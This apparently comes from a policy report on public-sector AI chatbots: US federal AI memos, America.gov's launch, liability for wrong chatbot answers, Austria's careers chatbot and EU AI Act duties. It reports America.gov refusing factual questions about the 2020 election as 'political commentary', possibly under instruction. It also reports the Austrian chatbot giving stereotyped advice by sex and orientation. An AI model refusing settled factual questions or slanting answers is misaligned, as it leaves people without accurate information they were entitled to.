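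The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that the new memo merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that agencies kept their Chief AI Officers, governance boards and public inventories of AI systems.

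| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment and tests before launch | Required | Required |
| Unequal treatment of groups | For rights-impacting AI, assess effects on equity and fairness, and reduce discrimination | Describe any data about legally protected groups, and any plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Telling people about the AI | Public notice, and notice to people harmed by an AI-assisted decision | Not among the minimum practices |
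| Choosing a human instead | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | In pilots, when possible |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | When appropriate |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Losing the notice requirement matters most for a benefits service, because people who don't know that an AI system contributed to a refusal have little reason to question the system's role.

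M-25-21 covers almost every executive agency, including White House offices, but not national security systems. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), it was still in force in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised other agencies on how to apply it.

### High-impact AI and the seven practices

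AI is high-impact under M-25-21 if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on civil rights and privacy, on access to housing, jobs, credit and critical government services, and on health, infrastructure and sensitive government assets. A system can qualify even if a person oversees the decision.

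The memo also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact when they meet the "principal basis" test. One is the "ability to apply for" critical federal services and benefits. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't qualify must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can overrule the official. The agency must also publish a summary.

For high-impact uses, the agency must follow seven minimum practices. The last column gives an illustration for a chatbot that takes benefit applications.

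| Practice | What the agency must do | For a benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Test for results expected in real use and plan how to reduce risks | Specialists mark answers to several hundred real questions |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, likely harms, costs and an internal review | The assessment compares the chatbot with the existing phone line |
| Monitoring | Test and review the live system, including for changes after launch | Staff repeat a fixed test every week |
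| Training | Train operators to interpret the output and manage its risks | Staff learn to recognise an application that the chatbot has filled in wrongly |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | A duty officer can suspend a topic |
| Remedies | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | An official reconsiders a wrongly rejected application |
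| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they report | Each answer has a button for reporting errors |

Some of the federal minimum practices work well for models served by a provider. An agency that can't inspect the model must test it another way, such as by sending it questions and observing the answers. The impact assessment must also cover the effects of not using AI, so an agency can take into account people waiting on hold.

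The memo also lets the agency give its test data to the vendor and accept the vendor's results. Those results are weak evidence because a vendor that has the questions can tune its system to them, a problem the memo warns about in its procurement advice. An agency should withhold some questions from the vendor and have its own staff grade those answers.

None of the seven practices sets a pass mark. The memo requires a plan to discontinue a high-impact system that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but it leaves the agency to decide what that level is. Two agencies could get 80% accuracy on the same test, reach opposite conclusions, and both comply.

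Before launch, the agency must complete an impact assessment signed by the person who accepts the risk. But the memo tells agencies to place the authority to accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose an official who is responsible for the project's results. A reviewer who did not work on the system must comment first, but the reviewer also works for the agency and can't block the launch. At Canada's highest impact level, by contrast, a department needs permission from outside the department.

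The Chief AI Officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system on the grounds that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary. These are good safeguards, but they mostly apply after the waiver has taken effect.

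The Chief AI Officer who decides on waivers also has to promote AI within the agency. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". They can still decide on waivers honestly, but their work will be judged partly on whether launches succeed. It would be safer to require a second signature on waivers from the agency's inspector general or civil rights office.

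Pilots are exempt from the seven minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them, but the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. When possible, people must also be able to choose whether to take part. GOV.UK Chat's trials with a few hundred or a few thousand people would easily qualify as pilots under this rule, but a service open to the whole country from its first day would not.

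Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the practices. After that, an agency must stop using the AI part of any high-impact system that doesn't comply. The memo creates no rights for the public, so enforcement depends on OMB and the agencies. An American who gets a wrong answer from an agency can't sue on the ground that the agency skipped its impact assessment, whereas in Britain someone harmed by police software could take the force to court for failing to check it for bias.

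### Two meanings of bias

In the 2024 memo, bias meant unequal treatment of groups. An agency with a rights-impacting system had to find out whether the system worked worse for some groups, such as people of a particular race or sex or people with a particular disability, and reduce the difference. The library audits looked for the same kind of bias.

OMB gave the word another meaning in December 2025. Its memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, carries out an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for large language models that agencies buy:

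- **Truth-seeking.** The model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards an ideology. The order's main example of such an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

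Agencies enforce these principles mainly through contracts. They must ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works, and must give users a way to report answers that break the principles.

A chatbot can be politically biased without treating groups unequally, and vice versa. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about food assistance correctly for fluent English speakers but often misunderstands people who are still learning the language. It treats groups unequally, but it satisfies M-26-04 because its answers aren't political. A chatbot that tells everyone that one party's tax policy is the best in the country's history treats all groups alike but fails the neutrality principle.

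M-25-21 still lists discriminatory output among the risks of AI and requires impact assessments to address civil rights. But the assessment requirement applies only to high-impact systems, while M-26-04 covers language models that agencies buy for any purpose. An agency whose chatbot only provides information might therefore have to ask its vendor about ideological slant without having to test whether the chatbot's answers are worse for disabled people.

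Agencies should test for both kinds of bias, but an audit like the ones for libraries would not detect political slant. To test for slant, an agency can ask the model about similar actions by presidents of each party and check whether it applies the same standard to both.

The two principles in M-26-04 can also seem to conflict. If official statistics contradict one politician's claims more often than another's, a truthful chatbot will contradict that politician more often, and supporters may mistake this for bias. The truth-seeking principle should take priority on questions of fact, because a chatbot that corrected both parties equally would have to leave some errors uncorrected. America.gov ran into this problem on the day it launched.

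### America.gov at launch

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and shared technology, operates America.gov, according to *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026). A White House team called the National Design Studio built the site. President Trump created the team in August 2025 to improve the usability and appearance of federal services (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). Joe Gebbia, an Airbnb co-founder and now the government's chief design officer, said that Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok power the answers. The site doesn't prominently display which models it uses.

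America.gov draws on about 29,000 government websites and links to the pages behind each answer. Users don't need an account. They can type or speak a question. They can also upload a letter from an agency and ask what it means (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). The site advises them to double-check important information.

At launch the site could only give information, and it declined some requests for financial, tax or legal advice. That limit is hard to apply consistently because the site also invites people to describe their "dates, state, and circumstances" for a better answer, and whether a particular person qualifies for a benefit is a legal question. Someone who uploads a refusal letter and asks what to do next is seeking something very close to legal advice.

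At the launch, Trump signed an executive order to connect the site to agencies' systems. Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, reports that the order gives OMB 90 days, until 28 December 2026, to tell agencies how to connect. The order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year and excludes tax filing, the military and the intelligence agencies. People will sign in through Login.gov, the government's shared account system. According to the site, by early 2027 they will be able to complete forms, applications and renewals in one place, including enrolling in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

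In an early outside test, Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, published the day after the launch, reports both right and wrong answers. By the formula used earlier for Alaska's test, even 37 correct answers out of 37 would have been compatible with an error rate of almost 8%. Results on contested medical topics are also weak evidence of how well the chatbot explains passport renewals.

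Retrieval grounding does not prevent false answers when the official source is wrong, which is a risk for the chatbot's health answers. These cite agencies run by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In November 2025 the CDC rewrote its page on autism to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, although many large studies have found no link. A chatbot that summarised such a page accurately would mislead parents, and an accuracy test that checks answers only against official pages would count the summary as correct. The answer key for health questions therefore needs input from outside specialists.

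### Changing answers about the 2020 election

On launch day, America.gov told users that Joe Biden had won the 2020 presidential election, contradicting Trump's long-standing false claim that he had won it himself. The chatbot also contradicted Trump on grocery prices and farm bankruptcies, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026). It soon began refusing to answer some of these questions. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) and an AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), reported on the changes into the next day.

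| When | Question | Response | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday morning, 29 September | Have grocery prices fallen sharply? | No, with official figures | Legum |
| During Trump's launch speech | Political questions | The site began to refuse | Associated Press, cited by Stan |
| Tuesday afternoon | The same question about groceries | Refusal | Legum |
| Tuesday evening | Similar questions | Answers again | Legum |
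| Wednesday, about 9:15 am | The 2020 result, the attack on the Capitol, and Barack Obama's birthplace | Refusals | Lotz |
| Wednesday | The 2020 result, asked from Arkansas | Biden won | Lotz |
| Wednesday | Was there widespread fraud in 2020? | Refusal, though the chatbot still corrected a claim about inflation | The Straits Times |
| Wednesday afternoon | The same questions as at 9:15 | Answers again | Lotz |

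The White House responded that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to give Americans the most accurate and reliable federal information, without confirming or denying that anyone had changed the chatbot's instructions. GSA did not immediately reply to Lotz's request for information about the chatbot's guardrails, and the chatbot returned a message that it could not share its internal instructions.

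Nobody has established the cause. Legum writes that the administration censored the chatbot, but he infers this from its answers. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at OPM, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. An election question may be close to what the model classifies as "too political", so the same instructions sometimes produce an answer and sometimes a refusal. Gemini and Grok may also differ in what they classify as too political. America.gov stores some answers for up to two hours and reuses them, so many people could receive the same chance refusal. The wording of a question also seemed to affect the result. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

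The refusals on Wednesday morning are some evidence against pure chance. Lotz asked about three subjects and was refused each time, as was an editor in New Jersey who asked the same questions. If each question had an independent 50% chance of refusal, six refusals in a row would happen 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). But the editor may have received stored copies of Lotz's answers. In that case, only three refusals would be independent, and three in a row would happen 12.5% of the time.

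Deliberate changes would also have to explain why the chatbot refused, answered, refused and answered again within about 30 hours. Staff might have added an instruction, withdrawn it and tried a new version. They might also have released a new version to some users first, which would explain why New Jersey and Arkansas got different answers on the same day. The published answers are consistent with several of these explanations.

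An outside group could easily have run a better test by asking the same question 50 times an hour from several places. A jump in refusals from 2% to 80% within an hour would have ruled out chance, while a steady 40% all day would have pointed to a badly defined boundary between what the chatbot should answer and what it should refuse. The group still couldn't have told whether GSA or one of the model providers had caused a jump.

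A public log of changes, like the audit trail described earlier, would have settled much of this dispute. If the log had shown a new instruction on Tuesday afternoon, the remaining question would have been whether the instruction was justified. If it had shown no change, and outsiders could trust that it was complete, the innocent explanations would have become much more likely. Even a complete log can't prove motive, since an official can write "improved consistency" beside a change made to please the president.

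Federal records law may not fill the gap. The National Archives, which decides what agencies must preserve, issued guidance in August 2026 on material that AI systems use and produce. Graham (2026) reports in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* that the guidance sets no "one size fits all" approach. Agencies therefore have to judge what to keep, and even an archived record would not help a voter who wants an explanation the same week.

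An elected government may reasonably limit what its website covers. America.gov's stated scope excludes campaign and party information, and a passport service doesn't need to discuss elections. But the winner of a past election is a matter of official record, and the National Archives publishes the electoral votes. The chatbot called this "political commentary", which is strange for a site advertised as giving answers from official sources. A government that wants to exclude such questions should write the rule before launch and apply it to every election, including those its own side won.

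Governments also rewrite ordinary web pages for political reasons, but every visitor sees the same text, and outside archives can save copies from before and after the change. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, so the public has no single text to compare. The site's promise that third parties never influence the accuracy of its answers does not mention influence from the government itself.

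M-26-04 does not clearly solve this problem either. Its truth-seeking principle supports the original answers about 2020, but the memo mainly imposes terms on vendors, and in this case the government may have written the relevant instructions itself.

### Does America.gov count as high-impact?

The America.gov chatbot probably doesn't meet M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI at present. The definition covers output that serves as a principal basis for "decisions or actions", and the memo elsewhere makes clear that these must be an agency's. If the chatbot wrongly tells someone like the widow in the Canadian example that she doesn't qualify, the agency hasn't made a decision.

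One could reasonably argue the opposite, because the definition includes effects on "access to critical government resources or services", and the widow has lost access as surely as if an official had refused her. The memo also states that AI can create risk when it "merely informs" a decision, but that passage is meant to help agencies understand risks and does not extend the definition.

Agencies have tended to read the rule narrowly. OPM concluded in August 2026 that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. Its chief information officer said agencies had been "overly cautious". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objected that such a tool can strongly influence who gets a job without being subject to the minimum practices, according to FedScoop.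 An agency that accepts OPM's reasoning is unlikely to classify a chatbot with no role in official decisions as high-impact.

The answer should change when people can apply for services through the site. The presumed list includes the "ability to apply for" critical federal services, and Medicare surely counts as critical. Buying a national park pass through the same chat box probably would not count. Because the rules apply to each use of AI, GSA might have to assess only some of the site's functions.

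GSA could still argue that the chatbot only helps people fill in forms and that officials make the decisions. This argument works if the chatbot copies a user's answers into the standard form and the user checks the form before sending it, because the output is then closer to a draft than to a decision. It doesn't work if the chatbot chooses which form the user needs or stops the application because the user seems ineligible, since an official may then never see the people it turns away.

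The argument also depends on officials having time to review what the chatbot sends them. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture, which runs the main federal food assistance programme, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If an exemption depends on independent review by staff, the agency should have to show that the review happens, because a reviewer who approves 400 applications a day and changes none of them is not deciding independently. The agency could record how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the system.

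OMB could remove the uncertainty in its instructions to agencies by stating that every application function on America.gov is high-impact until GSA shows otherwise, and that each one must pass its own accuracy test. GSA could then open a single form to a limited group of volunteers under the pilot exemption. Passport renewal would be a sensible first choice because a mistake usually delays the applicant, while a mistake about Medicare can cost someone money for life.

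### Who pays for a wrong answer

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew and applied for the money, but the airline refused.

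In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected that claim because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was more reliable than another. He received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

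The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is persuasive. The airline chose the chatbot, wrote the policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it. Moffatt could have clicked the link, but it is hard to justify blaming people for not searching through pages when the chatbot is meant to save them from doing so. The case also makes a general disclaimer like the one New York used for MyCity a weaker defence, although the tribunal did not have to decide whether a prominent warning would have changed the outcome.

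A person misled by the US federal government is in a much worse position. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with a disability pension, wanted to know how much he could earn without losing it. Congress had tightened the rule several years earlier, but Navy staff told him the old one and gave him an official form that repeated it. Richmond took extra work driving a school bus, exceeded the new limit and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

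The Supreme Court ruled against him in *OPM v. Richmond* (1990). Under the Constitution, the Treasury can pay out money only as Congress has authorised by law, and the law did not entitle Richmond to a pension for those months. An employee's mistake could not change that, however reasonable it was to rely on the advice. A claim like Moffatt's would also usually fail, because the statute that allows people to sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims based on misrepresentation. The New York commissioner who said that an Air Canada case "can't happen to government" was nearly right about federal benefits, since the government would probably win.

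The rule has a serious justification, because if an official's error could create a right to money, careless or corrupt staff could spend funds that Congress had never approved. The Court also feared that agencies would respond to liability by giving the public less information. A chatbot makes that fear more realistic. If the government were liable and one outdated page caused 10,000 pensioners to each lose what Richmond did, it would owe almost $40 million.

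But the money is lost either way, and Richmond's rule leaves each person to bear the loss alone. The rule also removes a financial incentive to correct errors. Air Canada had that incentive after the ruling, but an agency that gives wrong advice about a benefit may even save money. Where courts won't compensate people afterwards, a test before launch is one of the few protections they have, so it is odd that federal policy requires one only when the agency itself makes a decision.

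Congress can soften the rule for a particular programme, as it has for Medicare. Suppose the America.gov chatbot wrongly tells a woman of 65 that she can delay enrolling in Part B, which covers doctors' bills, without a penalty. Her premium will generally rise by 10% for every full year she waits, usually for as long as she has the cover. But the government may correct an enrolment mistake that results from an error or misrepresentation by a federal "officer, employee, or agent". It is uncertain whether those words cover a chatbot, since Congress wrote them long before chatbots existed. The sensible reading is that a chatbot's answers on an official site count as statements by the agency that runs it, as the tribunal held for Air Canada. OMB or Medicare's administrators could announce this before enrolments begin.

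The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, issued a recommendation on automated legal guidance in 2022. It suggested that agencies consider whether to protect people from penalties if they relied on such guidance in good faith, and that they tell users what they decide. This is a good compromise with *Richmond*, because an agency with statutory discretion over a penalty can cancel it without paying anyone a benefit that Congress did not authorise. For example, it could cancel a fine for someone who filed a form late on the chatbot's advice, but it still couldn't pay a pension to someone who never qualified.

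The Conference also recommended that users be able to get a written record of their exchange, with the date and time. America.gov lets people copy an answer, but copied text is easy to alter, so it proves little. The executive order forbids the site to create "a centralized Federal system of records" on Americans, which protects privacy well but may leave the government with no copy to check against. GSA could resolve this by letting users download a receipt with the question, the answer, the time, the version of the service and a digital signature showing that nobody has altered it. The user would hold the only copy, and the woman who enrolled late in Medicare could show an official what the site had told her.

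## Austria's careers chatbot and the duties in the EU AI Act

Unlike questions about Medicare enrolment, questions about choosing a career usually have no single right answer, so a service can treat people unequally without making a factual error that anyone could report. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, faced this problem in January 2024, when its new careers chatbot, the Berufsinfomat, seemed to suggest different jobs to women and men.

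The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets duties according to risk, requires little more for the Berufsinfomat than a notice that users are talking to a machine. The Act would require much more if the AMS let the same software rank job seekers or allocate training places.

### How the AMS built the chatbot

The AMS opened the Berufsinfomat on 3 January 2024 to answer questions about occupations, training and pay in many languages. *Austria launches new chatbot to help job-seekers* (Previdelli, 2024) reported that it was estimated to cost €300,000 and expected to receive 15,000 questions a month.

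The chatbot uses retrieval grounding. It searches about 100,000 pieces of AMS content about jobs and courses, which it reprocesses daily, and passes the relevant ones to an OpenAI model that writes the answer. The company GoodGuys supplied the software, and the federal computing centre ran it. Kocher (2024), then the labour minister, told parliament in March that the AMS had not sought other offers because GoodGuys already had experience with generative AI, including in tourism. By his figures, the AMS had paid €275,160 by the end of 2023 and expected to pay up to €231,978 more by the end of March, for a total of about €507,000.

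During testing before launch, the developers allowed questions outside the chatbot's subject and let it use more of the model's general knowledge. Kocher lists both changes as improvements. In June 2026, however, Mader, who heads the AMS's work on careers information, said in *Mit unserem KI-Tool AMS-Berufsinfomat haben wir im AMS also eine schlagkräftige Antwort* that the AMS had not been able to completely stop the model from using its general knowledge, and gave stereotyped job suggestions as an example of the result. The AMS could not have removed this risk, but it seems to have increased it by letting the chatbot use more of that knowledge.

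### What the screenshots can prove

On 11 January 2024, opposition members of parliament sent the minister a list of questions with screenshots attached. *Inakzeptable Stereotypen und Bias bei der neuen AMS-KI*, by Lindner, Holzleitner and Kucharowits, compares the chatbot's answers to a woman and a man who apparently each had a child and two completed apprenticeships. The chatbot suggested teaching, social work with children or massage to the woman, and mechatronics, electrical engineering, warehouse logistics or food retail to the man.

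In another screenshot, the chatbot suggested fashion, photography and graphic design to a gay man who, according to the MPs, had said nothing about his interests. In a third, it told someone with HIV that employers should be willing to make adjustments such as assistive technology.

These screenshots show that the chatbot gave such answers at least once, but not how often. They also don't show whether the user's sex made the difference, because a chatbot's answers vary by chance. Suppose it recommended caring work in 40% of its answers to women and men alike. If a woman and a man each asked the same question, there would be a 24% chance that only the woman was recommended caring work (0.4 × 0.6). Someone who tried ten such pairs would have a 94% chance of getting at least one result like this to post online (1 − 0.76¹⁰). A proper test would repeat each question many times and count all the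 answers, as the name-based audits of library models did. Prietl (2024), a gender researcher, cites the Berufsinfomat as an example of a chatbot that reproduces stereotypes, but does not add new measurements.

Better evidence of a problem came from the AMS's own department for women's employment policy, which joined the tests in December 2023, a few weeks before launch, and reported problems with the chatbot's answers about gender. The developers looked for solutions, but Minister Kocher acknowledged that not every point had been resolved satisfactorily by launch. When MPs asked what control the department had, he described its feedback but mentioned no power to delay the launch. Such a power would have made the department's review a condition of opening the service.

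According to a second parliamentary question, published by the Austrian Parliament and also concerning criticism of the code, the AMS said the product's design was up to the contractor. But as in New York, the institution, here the AMS, had chosen both the contractor and the launch date.

### Repairs without published results

The AMS revised the chatbot on 5, 10 and 19 January. The last two revisions dealt with gender, childcare, sexual orientation, religion and nationality. By 20 January, users had asked about 140,000 questions. The developers searched these for keywords to find cases where gender might affect the answer. They found about 5,000 and compiled a test set of about 1,000.

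They then built an indicator that flags questions at risk of gender bias. The software rewrites a flagged question in gender-neutral terms before searching the AMS's pages. "I am a woman with two apprenticeships" might become "I am a person with two apprenticeships", so that a woman and a man with the same background get the same source material. The developers also added instructions to make the model more sensitive to bias when it writes the answer.

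This approach is more reliable than a prompt alone, because the search can't favour nursing for women if it never receives the word "woman". But neutral wording can also remove relevant information. A woman who asks about courses reserved for women would get a worse answer if the search left out her sex.

The developers ran 100 to 200 random questions from the gender set to check whether the indicator missed any it should have caught, and 100 to 200 from all questions to check whether it caught any it shouldn't have. Kocher gave no results for either test. Even 200 questions without a mistake would have been compatible with an error rate of 1.5%, by the formula used for Alaska's test.

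The AMS also chose weak measures of success. In another answer to parliament, Kocher (2024) listed five measures for the live service: the number of questions, the number about occupations, the number of languages, the share of answers that used general knowledge, and the types of device. None measures accuracy or bias. During the pilot, the AMS had at least asked its staff whether they were satisfied with the answers.

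The chatbot was still running in June 2026. According to Mader, staff meet monthly to discuss its content and review negative feedback. That should catch obvious mistakes, but feedback is a poor way to find stereotyping, because a woman who gets sensible-looking advice about social work can't see what advice a man with the same background would have received.

OECD's *Berufsinfomat* (2025), an entry in an international register of AI policies, mentions only one major update by July 2025, a redesign with further work on gender bias. Use has fallen since the launch. Users asked 159,000 questions in January 2024, but the total had reached only 210,000 by May, according to Erasmus+'s *Erfahrungen Workshop KI in der BBB* (2024). The AMS counted about 355,500 answers in 2024 and 122,150 in 2025, or about 10,000 a month.

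### How the AI Act classifies a service

The first step is to work out who has which duties. Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The AMS is most likely the provider of the Berufsinfomat, although OpenAI is the provider of the underlying model. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. A public body that commissions a chatbot and puts its name on it is therefore often both provider and deployer, and can't assume that the heavier duties fall on its contractor.

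Next comes a short list of banned practices in Article 5, such as social scoring. A careers chatbot is not among them.

The institution then compares the system's intended purpose with Annex III, a list of high-risk uses. Three entries matter to an employment service:

- **Education and training.** The list covers systems that decide who gets into schools or vocational training, or assign people to them.
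- **Employment.** It covers recruitment and selection, including targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.
- **Public benefits.** It covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them.

The Berufsinfomat describes jobs and courses to anyone who asks, so it does not fit any of these entries. A system's intended purpose is what its provider states in its instructions and publicity. The AMS decided from the start to keep AI away from legal questions and benefits, according to Mader, and that helps keep the chatbot off the list. But Previdelli's launch report listed visas among the chatbot's subjects, while Kocher told parliament that it was never meant to answer questions about residence permits. An institution should make sure its publicity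 matches the limits it relies on.

Article 6(3) exempts a system that matches an entry in Annex III from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document why the system qualifies. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work or economic situation.

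Article 50 requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The AMS tells users that they are not interacting with a real person and that mistakes are possible. The chatbot displayed a similar notice at launch, more than two and a half years before the duty applied. Such a notice does not address biased advice, since a woman can know she is talking to software and still take its suggestion.

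### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine |
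| 2 December 2027 | The duties for uses listed in Annex III, including Articles 26 and 27 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties for AI in products under EU safety law, such as toys (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | The final deadline for public authorities' older high-risk systems |

The exemption in the last row creates an awkward incentive to launch high-risk systems before the duties begin. A system already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, or until August 2030 if public authorities use it. An employment service that launched a ranking tool in November 2027 might run it for almost three years without an assessment. It would have to avoid significant design changes in that time, which could be difficult if the tool depends on a model that its provider hosts and later retires.

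### Equality law and data protection law

Other laws already apply to the Berufsinfomat. Austria's Equal Treatment Act bans discrimination in career guidance as well as in hiring. In 2023 the country's Equal Treatment Commission (Gleichbehandlungskommission) examined a complaint that a company had discriminated in career guidance and training on grounds of sex, religion, ethnicity and age (*Prüfungsergebnis gemäß § 12 GBK/GAW-Gesetz*, 2023). The complaint did not involve a chatbot, but it shows that the law can cover advice as well as decisions. If a human adviser may not steer women away from electrical work because they are women, the AMS should not be free to do so through software.

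In practice, discrimination is hard to prove. EU equality law helps claimants by asking them to establish only facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then show that there was none. A systematic test with matched questions could provide those facts, but a single pair of screenshots might not, and most users will never have either. In this respect, a ban that depends on complaints is weaker than Britain's equality duty, which requires public bodies to look for bias themselves.

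Data protection law deals mainly with what happens to the user's question. Kocher said the Berufsinfomat stores no user data and never receives the user's internet address, but the developers later searched 140,000 past questions, so somebody had kept the text. A question can identify a person even without a name or address, particularly if it mentions an unusual job in a small town. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives extra protection to information about health, religion and sexual orientation, and the screenshots show users typing such information. In early 2024, the AMS was sending each question to OpenAI outside the EU.

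Mader says that services should tell users not to enter personal data. That is good advice, but Kocher describes a chatbot that invites users to explain their own situation and then helps them choose a job. Users who get more useful answers have probably disclosed more about themselves.

Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to addressing unfair treatment. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Berufsinfomat probably falls outside the article because it only provides information, like the chatbots that Canada's Directive exempts.

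### If the chatbot began to rank people

The OECD entry says the Berufsinfomat "might scale into a job adviser". Germany's employment agency has announced a similar expansion for Klara, a voice assistant that began answering its phones on 22 September 2026. In four pilot states, Klara answers standard questions, such as general ones about unemployment benefit. The next stages will add personalised answers and then information from the caller's file, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Mehr Service und kürzere Wartezeiten* (2026).

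Each step of this kind can change the legal class of a service, even if the screen looks the same.

| What the chatbot does | Likely class under the Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Describes jobs and courses | Disclosure only | No use in Annex III |
| Tells a user whether she seems to qualify for a benefit | Uncertain | It evaluates eligibility, but may have no influence on the official decision |
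| Chooses which vacancies to show each user | Arguably high-risk | Annex III names targeted job advertisements |
| Ranks applicants for employers | High-risk | It evaluates candidates |
| Scores job seekers and allocates courses | High-risk | It assigns people to training, and the profiling rules out an exemption |

The AMS has already tried something like the last of these. Its earlier system, AMAS, predicted each job seeker's chance of finding work and was meant to help staff allocate support. Digital Watch's *Discriminatory employment algorithm towards women and disabled* reports that one version of the model gave fewer points to women, disabled people and people over 30, and deducted points from women with children but not from men with children.

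The AMS defended the system in a 2019 letter to the equality ombud, *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus*. The service said it had so far only analysed and categorised people and had not yet "treated" anyone on the basis of the model. Its head, Johannes Kopf, also argued that the system did not breach Article 22 because the decisions were not purely automated.

The data protection authority nevertheless stopped the project in 2020 and demanded a legal basis, according to a summary on the German news site netzpolitik.org (*Schlagwort*). The case went to the courts. Kopf's argument has since become weaker, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The system would therefore still fall under Article 22 if an adviser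 nearly always followed the chatbot's ranking.

Fairness tests of AMAS came late. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, which used data on young job seekers in Vienna, describes itself as the first empirical evaluation of the model to focus on fairness measures. Under the AI Act, an institution would have to consider harms from unfair treatment before using such a system.

### What Articles 26 and 27 would require

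From December 2027, Article 26 will require the deployer of a new high-risk system to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must monitor the system, check that any input data under its control is relevant and representative, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployer must also tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. If the AMS added ranking to the Berufsinfomat, it would have to reconcile keeping these logs with its promise to store no user data.

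Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry it out for every high-risk use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. The duty also covers companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The assessment has six parts, shown here with invented entries for a chatbot that allocates courses.

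| What the assessment must contain | Example |
|---|---|
| The processes in which the deployer will use the system | The chatbot scores applicants and an adviser confirms each place |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Every working day during a one-year trial |
| The groups of people likely to be affected | Job seekers, especially parents, older people and people with limited German |
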